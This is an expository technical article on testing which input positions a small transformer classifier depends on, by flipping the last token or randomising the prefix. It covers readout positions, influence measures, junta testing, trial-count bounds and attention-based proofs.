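# Testing which input positions a small transformer uses by flipping the last token or randomising the prefix

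## The two tests and the models they are applied to

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, characters or single bits) and lets each position use information from other positions. A transformer classifier gives the whole sequence one label, such as "valid" or "invalid". Researchers often train very small classifiers, with one layer or a few, on artificial rules because they then know the correct label for every possible input.

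Two tests help show which parts of the input a small transformer classifier depends on. The final-token flip changes the last token and leaves the rest alone. Prefix randomisation keeps the last token and replaces everything before it with the same number of random tokens. In both cases, the experimenter reruns the trained model and checks whether its output has changed.

High accuracy does not show that a model uses every input position. Suppose the rule is "accept only strings made entirely of 1s", and a classifier checks only the last five bits, accepting if all five are 1. On a test set of half valid strings and half random invalid ones, it labels every valid string correctly and about 31 in 32 of the invalid ones. Its accuracy is therefore about 98.4 per cent, even if the strings are hundreds of bits long.

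Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, had to avoid this problem when they trained networks on 18 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). Uniformly random strings often look so different from valid ones that a network can tell them apart without learning the underlying algorithm. They therefore generated half of their candidate invalid strings by making a few random edits to valid ones. Natural text offers similar shortcuts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite a well-known collection of sentence pairs in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur when one sentence follows from the other. The training and test data share this pattern, so a model that exploits it scores well on both.

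### Parts of a transformer classifier

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) defines the architecture as follows. Each token has a vector, called its embedding, and each position also has a vector. The model combines the two, for instance by adding them, so a 1 in third place and a 1 in eighth place enter the first layer as different vectors. Each layer then computes a new vector, called the hidden state, for every position.

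Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For positions i and j the model computes a score sᵢⱼ, usually the product of a "query" vector from position i and a "key" vector from position j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Position i then receives a sum of the other positions' vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A small feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately.

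Many transformers have a causal mask, which removes later positions from these sums. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, write the mask as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the attended position comes strictly before the attending one. Other versions also let a position attend to itself. If a causal mask is implemented correctly, changing the last token cannot alter any hidden state at an earlier position. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, found two released language models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, in which a programming error let later tokens affect earlier states. Both are far larger than the classifiers discussed here and mix attention with other mechanisms.

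The remaining part is the residual path, through which each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state instead of overwriting it. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (Chen and Zou, 2024) analyses a small attention-only classifier in which the new state is the old state plus the average output of the attention heads. A token's embedding can therefore reach the top layer at its own position even if no position attends to it. Researchers also call this path the residual stream, a notion that course notes from the Bau Lab trace to a post by the AI company Anthropic.

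### Where the label comes from

After its last layer, the classifier has one hidden state per position but outputs a single label. It computes that label from the hidden state at one position, called the readout position. The choice of readout position affects how a flip of the last token can reach the output.

Butoi and colleagues take the model's output from the last content token. The model multiplies that token's final hidden state by a learned vector, adds a constant, converts the sum into a probability and accepts the input if that probability is at least one half. The flipped token is therefore at the readout position. It can affect the label through the residual path, and because it also supplies the query, it can change how much attention every other token gets.

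Hahn and Li and Cotterell instead add an end-of-sequence token after the content, and Chen and Zou append a class token for the same purpose. The last content token is then one position before the readout and can affect it only through attention. The final-token flip still changes the last *content* token, because the end token is the same for every input and carries no information about the string. Prefix randomisation leaves both the last content token and the end token unchanged.

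Some classifiers average the final hidden states over all positions instead of reading from a single position. In a causal model without an end token, the flip then changes only one of the n vectors in the average. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how often a small change in the input can move the pooled vector by more than a chosen distance. The limit includes a factor of 1/√n for averaging and 1 for a single token's state. These limits do not predict a change rate, because they apply to small numerical disturbances and swapping a token may not be small. They are still a reason to be careful when comparing flip results between classifiers with different readouts.

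Accuracy may not distinguish readout at the final token from averaging over tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) adapted language models of up to 8 billion parameters to classify patents. The two methods came within 0.01 of each other on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A learnable class token did much worse. In a causal model, a class token is useful only at the end, because at the front it could attend only to itself.

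### The two procedures on eight bits

Suppose the input is 01101001. The experimenter freezes the trained model's weights, runs the model on this input, and records the label and the raw scores.

For the final-token flip, the experimenter changes the last token of 01101001 from 1 to 0, runs the model on both strings and compares the outputs. A larger vocabulary allows several replacements, so the experimenter has to state how they chose the new token.

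For prefix randomisation, the experimenter keeps the final 1 and draws seven new bits. One draw might give 11001011, another 00111001. The length stays at eight so that the kept token remains at the same position, with the same position vector. Some of the redrawn bits will match the old ones by chance. Worked out by hand, with no model involved, four simple rules give these answers:

| Input | Last bit is 1 | First bit is 1 | First bit equals last | Even number of 1s |
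|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110100**1** (original) | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0110100**0** (last bit flipped) | no | no | yes | no |
| 1100101**1** (random prefix A) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0011100**1** (random prefix B) | yes | no | no | yes |

The last-bit rule changes its answer only when the last token is flipped, and the first-bit rule only when the prefix is replaced. Prefix B changes none of the four answers, even though three of the rules use the prefix, so an unchanged answer after a single draw is weak evidence that a model ignores the prefix. Random tokens can also produce a kind of input that the model was never trained on, and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with the rule.

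Prefix randomisation can also keep the last k tokens instead of just one, and the choice of k can change the result. For example, the earlier classifier checks only whether the last five bits are all 1. Starting from a string of forty 1s, if the test keeps only the last bit, it redraws four of the five bits that count, and the label changes in 15 draws out of 16, so the classifier seems to depend on the whole string. If the test keeps the last five bits, the classifier's label never changes, while the correct label almost always does.

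### Labels, logits and accuracy

The simplest outcome to compare is the predicted label. The change rate is the share of trials in which the intervention changes it.

The predicted label doesn't show how close the decision was. The logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two labels, can fall from 4 to 0.5 without changing the label. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of how language models choose between two names, separately reports accuracy, which is how often the correct name scores higher, and the mean logit difference, which is how much higher it scores on average. In a fully trained model with 160 million parameters, the mean logit difference was 3.79 in favour of the correct name. Replacing one hidden state, at the first mention of the wrong name, with random noise increased it by another 2.08. Accuracy could hardly have shown this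 change because it was already near its maximum.

Accuracy after an intervention has to be measured against the correct label for the new input, which may differ from the original label. Under the rule "even number of 1s", known as parity, flipping any bit reverses the correct label. A correct model therefore changes its label at every final-token flip, and a model that keeps its label is wrong on exactly one of the two strings. Under the rule "first bit is 1", flipping the final token leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that changes its label is wrong on one of the two strings. A high change rate therefore can't be judged good or bad without the correct labels. Even a parity model that gets both strings of every pair wrong has a change rate of 100 per cent, the same as a correct model.

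Gardner and colleagues built an evaluation method on this point. Their contrast sets consist of small expert edits to test examples that typically change the correct answer, and a model passes a set only if it gets every member right. Adversarial examples are nearly the reverse, since they change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent. Failing a set shows that the model departs from the intended rule near that example, but passing does not establish that it follows the rule, because nobody can check every nearby input. The same limit applies to flips and random prefixes.

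### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The output depends on a position if two inputs that differ only at that position can get different outputs. If the model runs without randomness, one changed label after flipping the final token proves that the output depends on that token. A changed label after randomising the prefix proves only that the output depends on something in the prefix, since randomising usually changes several tokens at once. An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because some other token may be enough by itself to keep the label the same.

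The claim that *the output depends on the last position alone* covers all inputs, so any two strings with the same last token must get the same label. Li and Cotterell use the established term "definite" for languages in which a suffix of some fixed length decides membership. An experimenter can check the claim for eight-bit inputs by running all 256 strings, but there are about a trillion forty-bit strings, and a sample of them can refute the claim but not prove it. Proof is sometimes possible by other means. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs (2025)* describes an algorithm that can certify, for a one-layer model trained on news text, that the output stays the same under every reordering of a chosen group of tokens. The guarantee does not cover replacing those tokens with arbitrary others.

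A claim that a model attends to a position describes its attention weights, which are quantities inside the computation. A large weight on a position is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output to depend on it. The one-layer classifier in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) illustrates both points. Its output is u · Σ φⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the vector of the token at position j, φⱼ is the attention weight on it and u is a learned vector. The last token supplies the query that sets all the weights, so it can change the label even with almost no weight on itself, by moving weight from one earlier token to another. Conversely, if both possible bits at some position give the same attention score and the same product with u, flipping that bit does not change the output, however much weight it gets.

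Huang and colleagues study a task called even pairs, in which the model must decide whether the neighbouring pairs "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. The string aabba has one of each, so the answer is yes. The total is even exactly when the first and last tokens are the same, so a model could compute the label either by counting pairs through the whole string or by comparing those two tokens. Because the two rules agree on every possible input, comparing outputs cannot show which one a model uses.

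Parity and "first bit equals last" are a milder case. The trials in the table cannot distinguish them because their columns change together, but flipping a middle bit would. To investigate the procedure itself, researchers have to intervene inside the model, for example by activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another.

### Where the method comes from

The two tests have no standard name, and no known paper introduced them as a pair, but their components appear in earlier work. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from the input of trained sentiment classifiers and measured how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the decision. Some words had negative importance, meaning that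 the model did better without them. Like the flip test, this method freezes the model, alters the input and compares outputs, but the flip test replaces a token instead of erasing it.

The closest match in form is the audit by Kim and colleagues, who also run a model on two sequences that differ only in the final token, but for a different purpose. They compare the hidden states at all earlier positions, which should be exactly the same in a correct causal model, and exclude the final position, where the changed token is supposed to have an effect. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show whether a classifier uses its last token. They relate the audit to metamorphic testing, a software engineering practice that checks relations between outputs when the correct outputs are unknown.

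*Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow (2026)* reports a related prefix experiment on three language models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The experiment shuffles the first 20 to 95 per cent of each text and measures how the predictions for later tokens change. Shuffling is a weaker intervention than redrawing the prefix at random, because it keeps the same tokens. A perfect parity classifier would give the same answer after every shuffle, even though that answer depends on every bit.

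The theory has a precedent in the study of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Mathematicians fix some of a circuit's input bits and work out how many of the others can still affect the output. Hahn applied this idea to transformers to prove limits on what certain kinds of attention can compute.

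## What the change rates measure, and how many trials they need

A change rate from an experiment estimates a quantity that depends on the trained model and on how the experimenter draws the input strings. More trials bring the estimate closer to that quantity. The theory comes from Boolean function analysis, which studies functions from strings of bits to a single bit.

We treat the trained classifier as such a function f, which takes a string x of n bits and returns a label, 0 or 1. We also assume that x is uniform, meaning all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely, so each bit is an independent fair coin toss. Real inputs are rarely uniform, and the change rates can differ on them.

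### Influence, block influence and average sensitivity

The influence of position i is the probability that flipping bit i changes the label:

Infᵢ(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

The final-token flip, run on uniformly random strings, estimates Infₙ(f), the influence of the last position.

Block influence applies to a set S of positions. Draw a second string y, independent of x, and copy its bits into x at the positions in S:

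B(S) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with the positions in S copied from y) ]

Prefix randomisation estimates B(S) for S = {1, …, n−1}. If the experimenter keeps the last k tokens, S is {1, …, n−k}. *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) uses this definition of B(S) for any finite vocabulary and any number of labels, as long as the tokens at different positions are independent.

The sensitivity of f at one string is the number of positions whose flip changes the label there. Average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all strings. As *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) notes, it equals the sum of the influences:

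AS(f) = Inf₁(f) + Inf₂(f) + … + Infₙ(f)

Both sides count the same pairs of a string and a position, one string by string and the other position by position. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) divide the sum by n to compare inputs of different lengths. The result is the probability that flipping a random position in a random string changes the label. The final-token flip always changes position n, so its rate can be far above or below this average.

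These definitions count changed labels. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) writes influence as the average of ((f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))/2)². For labels coded as +1 and −1, this gives the same number as before. The formula also accepts real-valued outputs, so an experimenter could apply it to the logit difference and detect changes that don't alter the label.

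### Flipping and redrawing use different scales

Flipping a bit always changes it, whereas redrawing a fair bit returns the old value half the time. The redraw rate for a single position is therefore half the flip rate, B({i}) = ½ Infᵢ(f). *Testing Juntas*, a survey by Blais (2010), multiplies block influence by 2 so that the two measures agree for a single position. His 2009 paper leaves the factor out, so a reader has to check which scale a published figure uses. The mismatch shrinks as the vocabulary grows, because a redraw repeats the old token less often: with 50 equally likely tokens, only 2 per cent of the time.

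The prefix rate also has a ceiling. Let p₁ be the share of strings ending in 1 that the model accepts, and p₀ the share of strings ending in 0 that it accepts. Prefix randomisation keeps the last bit, so the original and the altered string are two independent draws from the same group. If the group's acceptance share is p, their labels differ with probability 2p(1−p). Half of all strings end in each bit, which gives

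B(prefix) = p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)

Neither term can exceed 1/4, so with two labels and uniform bits the prefix rate can't exceed 1/2, whereas a flip rate can reach 1. A prefix rate of 50 per cent is therefore the largest value the test can give, and it doesn't mean that the prefix matters about half the time.

The ceiling applies to the average over base strings, the strings from which the trials start. A single base string can give a much higher rate. For example, the previous section's classifier, which checks whether the last five bits are all 1, changed its label in 15 draws out of 16 when the base string was all 1s. When base strings are drawn uniformly, p₁ is 1/16 and p₀ is 0, so the average rate is 15/256, or about 6 per cent.

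### Five rules on five bits

The following values are hand calculations for five exact rules on uniform five-bit strings, with no trained model involved.

| Rule | Flip last bit | Redraw positions 1–4 | Redraw positions 2–4 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit equals last | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| Even number of 1s (parity) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Last two bits are both 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
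| More 1s than 0s (majority) | 3/8 | 55/128 | 23/64 | 15/8 |

*Last bit is 1.* Every flip of the last bit reverses the answer, and no change to the prefix can affect it.

When the answer is whether the first bit equals the last, flipping the last bit always changes the answer, so the flip rate is 1. Redrawing the prefix changes the answer exactly when it changes the first bit, which happens half the time.

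For parity, any flip reverses the answer, so the flip rate is 1 at every position. The redrawn prefix has an even number of 1s with probability 1/2, whatever the original prefix was, so the prefix rate is 1/2.

If the rule is that the last two bits are both 1, flipping the last bit changes the answer only when the fourth bit is 1, so the flip rate is 1/2. Redrawing the prefix changes the answer only when the last bit is 1 and the redraw changes the fourth bit. Each of these happens half the time, independently of the other, so the change rate for redrawing the prefix is 1/4.

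For the majority of five bits, flipping the last bit changes the answer only when the other four split two against two. This happens for six of the 16 possible prefixes, so the flip rate is 6/16 = 3/8. For the prefix rate, suppose the last bit is 1. The answer is then "yes" if at least two of the first four bits are 1, which is true of 11 of the 16 prefixes. Two independent prefixes therefore give different answers with probability 2 × 11/16 × 5/16 = 110/256 = 55/128. If the last bit is 0, 11/16 and 5/16 swap places and the result is the same.

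As in the eight-bit trials of the previous section, the two tests cannot distinguish "first bit equals last" from parity. The first rule uses two positions and parity uses all five, but their true change rates are equal on each test, so more trials would not help. Redrawing only positions 2 to 4 does distinguish them, because the change rate is then 0 for the first rule and 1/2 for parity.

The Efron–Stein decomposition, which Blais uses, explains the coincidence. It splits a function into pieces, one for each set of positions, with weights that add up to 1. The block influence of S is the total weight of the pieces whose sets share at least one position with S. Both rules have half their weight on the constant piece, which belongs to the empty set. The other half is on the set {1, 5} for "first bit equals last" and on {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} for parity. When positions 1 to 4 are redrawn, they overlap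 both of those sets, while positions 2 to 4 overlap only parity's.

The flip rate and the prefix rate are on different scales, so comparing them directly can mislead. In the rule on the last two bits, the fourth and fifth bits have the same role and the other bits have none, yet the flip rate is 1/2 and the prefix rate is 1/4. Redrawing the last bit instead of flipping it also gives 1/4. For majority, the flip rate of 3/8 (0.375) is close to the prefix rate of 55/128 (0.43), but redrawing the last bit changes the answer only 3/16 of the time, less than half as often as redrawing the prefix.

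Average sensitivity does not show which input positions a function depends on. For example, "last bit is 1" and "last two bits are both 1" both have an average sensitivity of 1. In the first function this comes from one position with influence 1, and in the second from two positions with influence 1/2 each.

### From single positions to the whole prefix

Two inequalities in Blais's paper connect small blocks to large ones. For any sets S and T,

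B(S) ≤ B(S and T together) ≤ B(S) + B(T)

Redrawing more positions never lowers the true rate, so if the prefix rate is exactly 0, no smaller part of the prefix can have a positive rate. The prefix rate is also at most half the sum of the flip influences of the prefix positions. For majority, this limit is 4 × 3/16 = 0.75, and the true rate is 0.43. For uniform inputs, the prefix therefore can't have a large effect on average if the influences of its positions sum to nearly 0. On a particular string, however, changing several positions together can change the label even when no single flip does.

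*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related bound for random noise. If each bit flips independently with probability q, the label changes with probability at most q times the average sensitivity. Redrawing a fair bit flips it with probability 1/2, so randomising the prefix is noise with q = 1/2 on every bit except the last.

### How well the last token alone could do

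The prefix rate also limits how far the model can be from a rule that uses only the last token. To build the best such rule, look at all strings with a given last token and return whichever label the model gives most of them. If the model accepts a share p of those strings, this rule disagrees with it on the smaller of p and 1−p. That smaller share is never more than 2p(1−p) and never less than half of it. Averaging over the last token gives

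½ B(prefix) ≤ disagreement with the best last-token rule ≤ B(prefix)

Blais proves the upper limit for any set of kept positions and any number of labels. If the true prefix rate is 2 per cent, a lookup table with one entry per last token gives the same label as the model on 98 to 99 per cent of uniform strings. For majority on five bits, the best last-token rule is to copy the last bit. This rule is wrong on 5/16 of strings, or 31 per cent, which is within the inequality's range of 21 to 43 per cent.

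The flip rate for the final token determines exactly how closely a rule that ignores the last bit can match the model. Such a rule gives the same answer for a string and its flipped partner, so when the model labels the two differently, the rule disagrees with the model on one of them. The best such rule therefore disagrees with the model on a fraction of strings equal to half the flip rate. At a flip rate of 1, it disagrees on half the strings, which is no better than guessing.

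### How many trials a rate needs

An experimenter who can run all 2ⁿ strings gets the exact change rates. This doesn't require trying every pair of prefixes, because the prefix rate can be computed from p₀ and p₁. Longer strings require sampling. For inputs of more than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimated each model's average sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious estimate of the sampling error. In the form that Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer (2021) quote in *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries*, the probability that the average of N independent trials misses the true rate by η or more is at most

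2 · exp(−2Nη²)

Setting this bound to 5 per cent gives N = 738 for an error below five percentage points and N = 18,445 for an error below one point. With 10,000 strings, the same bound puts the error below 1.4 points. Distinguishing majority's prefix rate of 0.43 from parity's 0.5 takes about 1,500 trials by this formula, although less conservative methods need fewer.

A run with no changes at all calls for a different calculation. The usual normal approximation puts the margin of error at zero when the observed rate is zero, which is plainly wrong. If the true change rate is p, the probability of seeing no change in N independent trials is (1−p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

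upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99 per cent. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes at least 29 clean trials to bring the bound on a rate below 10 per cent, 299 to bring it below 1 per cent and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1 per cent. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

The approximation 3/N is known as the rule of three and is common in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand of complications that had not yet occurred in patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the same rule but also advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. This also matters for classifiers, because an experimenter who records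 only labels can miss shifts in the logit difference.

A bound of 1 per cent leaves room for real dependence. Imagine a classifier that returns the last bit, except that it returns the opposite if the first ten bits are all 1. A random prefix contains that pattern once in 1,024 draws. If the base strings don't contain it, 300 random prefixes reveal the exception with probability

1 − (1023/1024)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25

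So three experimenters out of four would see no change and might conclude that the classifier ignores the prefix. The chance of seeing a change rises to about 44 per cent if each trial uses a fresh random base string, because the original string can then also contain the pattern. If the base strings don't contain it, a 95 per cent chance of catching the exception takes 3,067 draws. An experimenter who already suspects this pattern can settle the question in one trial by putting it into the prefix.

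The same arithmetic applies to safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a study of test suites that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models, finds that a suite of 313 prompts has a 73.1 per cent chance of missing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

A clean run is still informative if the experimenter reports the upper bound it puts on the rate. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 520 prompts without a failure put the failure rate below 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the claim that a rate is below some tolerance from the claim that it is zero, since a clean run can support the first but no finite sample can support the second.

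The experimenter also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Using interim results to decide when to stop requires a different bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes this when deriving the same formula for the false alarms of an AI-text detector.

### Many prefixes on one string are not many inputs

All these bounds assume independent trials. If we draw 300 random prefixes for one base string, the draws are independent of each other, but they all share the same last token, so they measure the change rate for that base string only.

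If the rule is "last two bits are both 1" and the base string ends in 0, the answer is "no" whatever the prefix, so randomising the prefix would never change it, even in 300,000 draws. With a base string ending in 1, about half the draws would change the answer. The true prefix rate, averaged over all base strings, is 1/4, and neither base string gives an estimate close to that. Seeing no changes in 300 draws from the first string gives an upper bound of 1 per cent, which is correct for strings that end in 0 but badly wrong for the classifier as a whole.

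Using a few base strings helps less than one might expect. Suppose the experimenter draws ten random base strings and 30 prefixes for each, again 300 trials in total. The rate for a base string is either 0 or 1/2, depending on its last bit, so the variance between base strings is 1/16. The variance of the overall estimate is

(1/16)/10 + (1/8)/300 ≈ 0.0067

where 1/8 is the average variance among the prefixes of one base string. Three hundred trials with a fresh base string each would have a variance of (3/16)/300 ≈ 0.0006. The clustered experiment is therefore only as precise as about 28 independent trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* has a similar warning for text: documents that share an author or come from related prompts may not count as independent.

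For a fixed number of runs, using one random prefix per base string gives the best estimate of the average change rate. Using several prefixes per string shows whether the prefix matters for some strings and not for others. Repeating the final-token flip on a bit string adds no information, because each string has only one flipped version and a deterministic model always gives the same result on it.

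### Finding the positions that matter

Prefix randomisation tests whether the last token is enough to determine the output. Junta testing checks whether a function depends on at most k positions, without specifying which ones. Such a function is called a k-junta. "Last bit is 1" is a 1-junta, "first bit equals last" is a 2-junta, and parity on five bits is a 5-junta but not a 4-junta.

Junta testers redraw whole blocks of positions at once, because testing each position separately would take more tests as the string gets longer. The basic step, which Blais's survey calls the Independence Test, is to draw a random string, redraw a chosen block and check whether the output stays the same. Prefix randomisation is this test with the prefix as the block.

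If the output changes, at least one position in the block affects it, and a binary search can find one such position. The search uses hybrid strings, which take some positions from the original string x and the rest from the altered string y. Suppose there are 16 positions and the rule, unknown to the experimenter, is "positions 6 and 11 are both 1". Let x be all 0s, with label 0, and y all 1s, with label 1.

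| Run | Positions copied from y | Label | Search narrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 0 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1–12 | 1 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 1–10 | 0 | 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–11 | 1 | 11 |

At each step, the search keeps two strings with different labels and halves the set of positions where they differ. After four runs, it has one string with 1s in positions 1 to 10 and another with 1s in positions 1 to 11. These strings have different labels and differ only at position 11, so the function must depend on that position. For a forty-token input, the prefix has 39 positions, so once we know that something in the prefix matters, at most six extra runs identify a specific position that does.

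To find position 6, which the search has not found, the experimenter holds position 11 fixed and redraws the other 15. The label now changes in a quarter of the trials, when bit 11 is 1 and bit 6 comes out different. Another binary search leads to position 6. With positions 6 and 11 both fixed, redrawing the other 14 never changes the label.

Blais's tester repeats this procedure for up to 12(k+1)/ε rounds, where ε is a tolerance that the experimenter chooses. It rejects the claim "at most k positions" as soon as it has found relevant positions in k+1 separate blocks. For k = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means at most 240 rounds of two runs each, plus the searches. The total number of runs grows in proportion to

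k/ε + k log k

and doesn't depend on the length of the string. To achieve this, the tester first sorts the positions at random into blocks and searches among the blocks instead of the single positions. The proof uses 10²⁰k⁹/ε⁵ blocks, vastly more than a short string has positions, so for a small transformer the simpler search over positions is the sensible choice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, put its cost at the order of k/ε + k log n, and log n is tiny for strings of this length.

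For very small tolerances, the method in *Classes Testable with O(1/ϵ) Queries for ϵ Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) is better. It needs on the order of k2ᵏ + 1/ε runs. The factor k no longer multiplies 1/ε, which helps once ε is below about 1/(k2ᵏ).

Average sensitivity gives a lower bound on the number of positions a classifier uses. A k-junta has at most k positions with any influence, and no influence exceeds 1, so its average sensitivity is at most k. A classifier with an average sensitivity of 4.5 must therefore use at least five positions. The known guarantee for functions with low average sensitivity is weak. By Friedgut's junta theorem, which Haris and colleagues discuss, such a function agrees with a junta on all but a fraction ε of inputs, but the number of positions in that junta may be exponential in the average sensitivity divided by ε.

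Haris and colleagues consider the theorem's bound too loose to describe real models. They measured a gradient-based version of influence on texts of 256 tokens in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, all much larger than the classifiers discussed here. They found 5 to 10 tokens that each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and they say the theorem allows up to 1,024. But the influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten such tokens, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than it appears.

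### What "far from every k-position function" means

A function is ε-far from being a k-junta if every k-junta differs from it on at least a fraction ε of all strings. In Blais's later reference entry, also titled *Testing Juntas*, a tester must accept any k-junta and reject any function that is ε-far from being one, each with probability at least 2/3. If the function is not a k-junta but is closer than ε to one, the tester may give either answer.

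A tester can therefore accept a classifier that also depends on other positions. The classifier that reverses its answer when the first ten bits are all 1 depends on 11 positions, but it differs from the plain last-bit rule on only one string in 1,024. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, a tester may accept it as a 1-junta. Rejection by Blais's 2009 tester is much stronger evidence, because that tester never rejects a k-junta. It rejects only after finding k+1 pairs of strings, each with its own block of positions. The two strings in a pair differ only within that block and get different labels.

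The experimenter can skip the search when testing only the narrower claim that the last token is enough. If every last-token rule disagrees with the model on at least 1 per cent of strings, the prefix rate is at least 1 per cent, and 299 independent trials have a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one change. So 300 trials without a change support the claim that some last-token rule matches the model on about 99 per cent of uniform strings.

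Estimating the distance to the nearest k-junta is much harder when the positions are unknown. Blais lists as an open problem whether a small number of runs can approximate it. The method of Iyer and colleagues estimates the distance to within ε, but the number of runs grows roughly like 2 to the power √(k/ε), and the computing time is fully exponential. Once the experimenter has named the positions to keep, the difficulty largely disappears for small k, because the experimenter only needs to tally the model's labels for each combination of kept tokens.

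Blais describes how to get a rough count of the relevant positions efficiently, by running the tester with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. With high probability, the function is then close to a junta on k positions, where k is the last value tried, and is not a junta on fewer than k/2 positions.

Rules that accept very few strings need special care. The rule "accept only strings made entirely of 1s" depends on every position, but on forty uniform bits it disagrees with an always-reject function on only one string in about a trillion, so by the usual measure it is practically a 0-junta. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) instead measures disagreement relative to the number of accepted strings. It proves that if a function is far from every k-junta by this measure, then redrawing all but k positions of a random accepted string is fairly likely to turn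 acceptance into rejection. For a classifier with a rare positive label, prefix randomisation should therefore start from accepted strings, and the change rate from those starts should be reported separately.

Distance also depends on the input distribution. *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (2019) gives the example of a function that returns 1 if the first bit is 0 and otherwise returns the second bit. On uniform inputs, every function of a single position disagrees with it at least a quarter of the time, but if the first bit is always 0, the constant 1 always agrees with it.

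## What proofs about attention predict for the last token and the prefix

The change rates in the previous section apply to any function of a bit string. Transformers are a narrower class because attention averages over positions, and an average over many positions changes only slightly when one position changes. Several proofs show how this limits the effect of a single flip as the input gets longer. Whether the limits apply to the last token depends on where the classifier reads out its label.

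### One changed token among n

The basic limit, Lemma 5 in Hahn's paper, applies to soft attention, the kind described earlier, in which every position gets a positive weight. If an input has n symbols, the last of which is an end-of-sequence symbol where the classifier reads its label, then exchanging one earlier symbol changes the final hidden state at that last position by at most K/n, or O(1/n). The constant K depends on the weights and the number of layers but not on n.

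The proof assumes that the weights and the number of layers stay the same at every input length, and that token and position vectors have bounded size. It also assumes that the feed-forward network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

Under these assumptions all attention scores lie between −A and A for some fixed A, so the weight on any one position is at most

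e^(2A) / (e^(2A) + n − 1)

For A = 1 this is about 7 per cent at 100 positions and 0.7 per cent at 1,000. So in the first layer, every other position receives only a small share of the changed vector. At the changed position, however, the residual path carries the new embedding upwards at full size. In the next layer, each of the other positions averages over one position with a large change and a small weight, and many positions with changes of order 1/n. Its own change is therefore still of order 1/n, and the same argument applies to every layer up to the top.

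Swapping a token also shifts the attention weights. Hahn's printed proof omits this term, but the later version in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) includes it. The total shift in the weights across the unchanged positions is also of order 1/n, so the conclusion still holds.

The lemma puts no useful limit on the effect of prefix randomisation. Redrawing the prefix flips about half of its bits, and n/2 shifts of order 1/n can add up to a total shift that doesn't shrink as the input gets longer.

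Hahn has a stronger theorem for hard attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits at well-chosen values can make the output of such a transformer depend on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not depend on the string's length. The fixed bits get the highest attention scores, so the heads attend to almost none of the others. Random prefixes rarely have this effect, because they are unlikely to contain all the chosen values.

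### The readout position is exempt

Lemma 5 limits the effect of flipping a token before the readout position. This includes the last content token when an end symbol follows it. If the last content token is at the readout position, the residual path carries the flip directly to the output, so the effect need not shrink with length.

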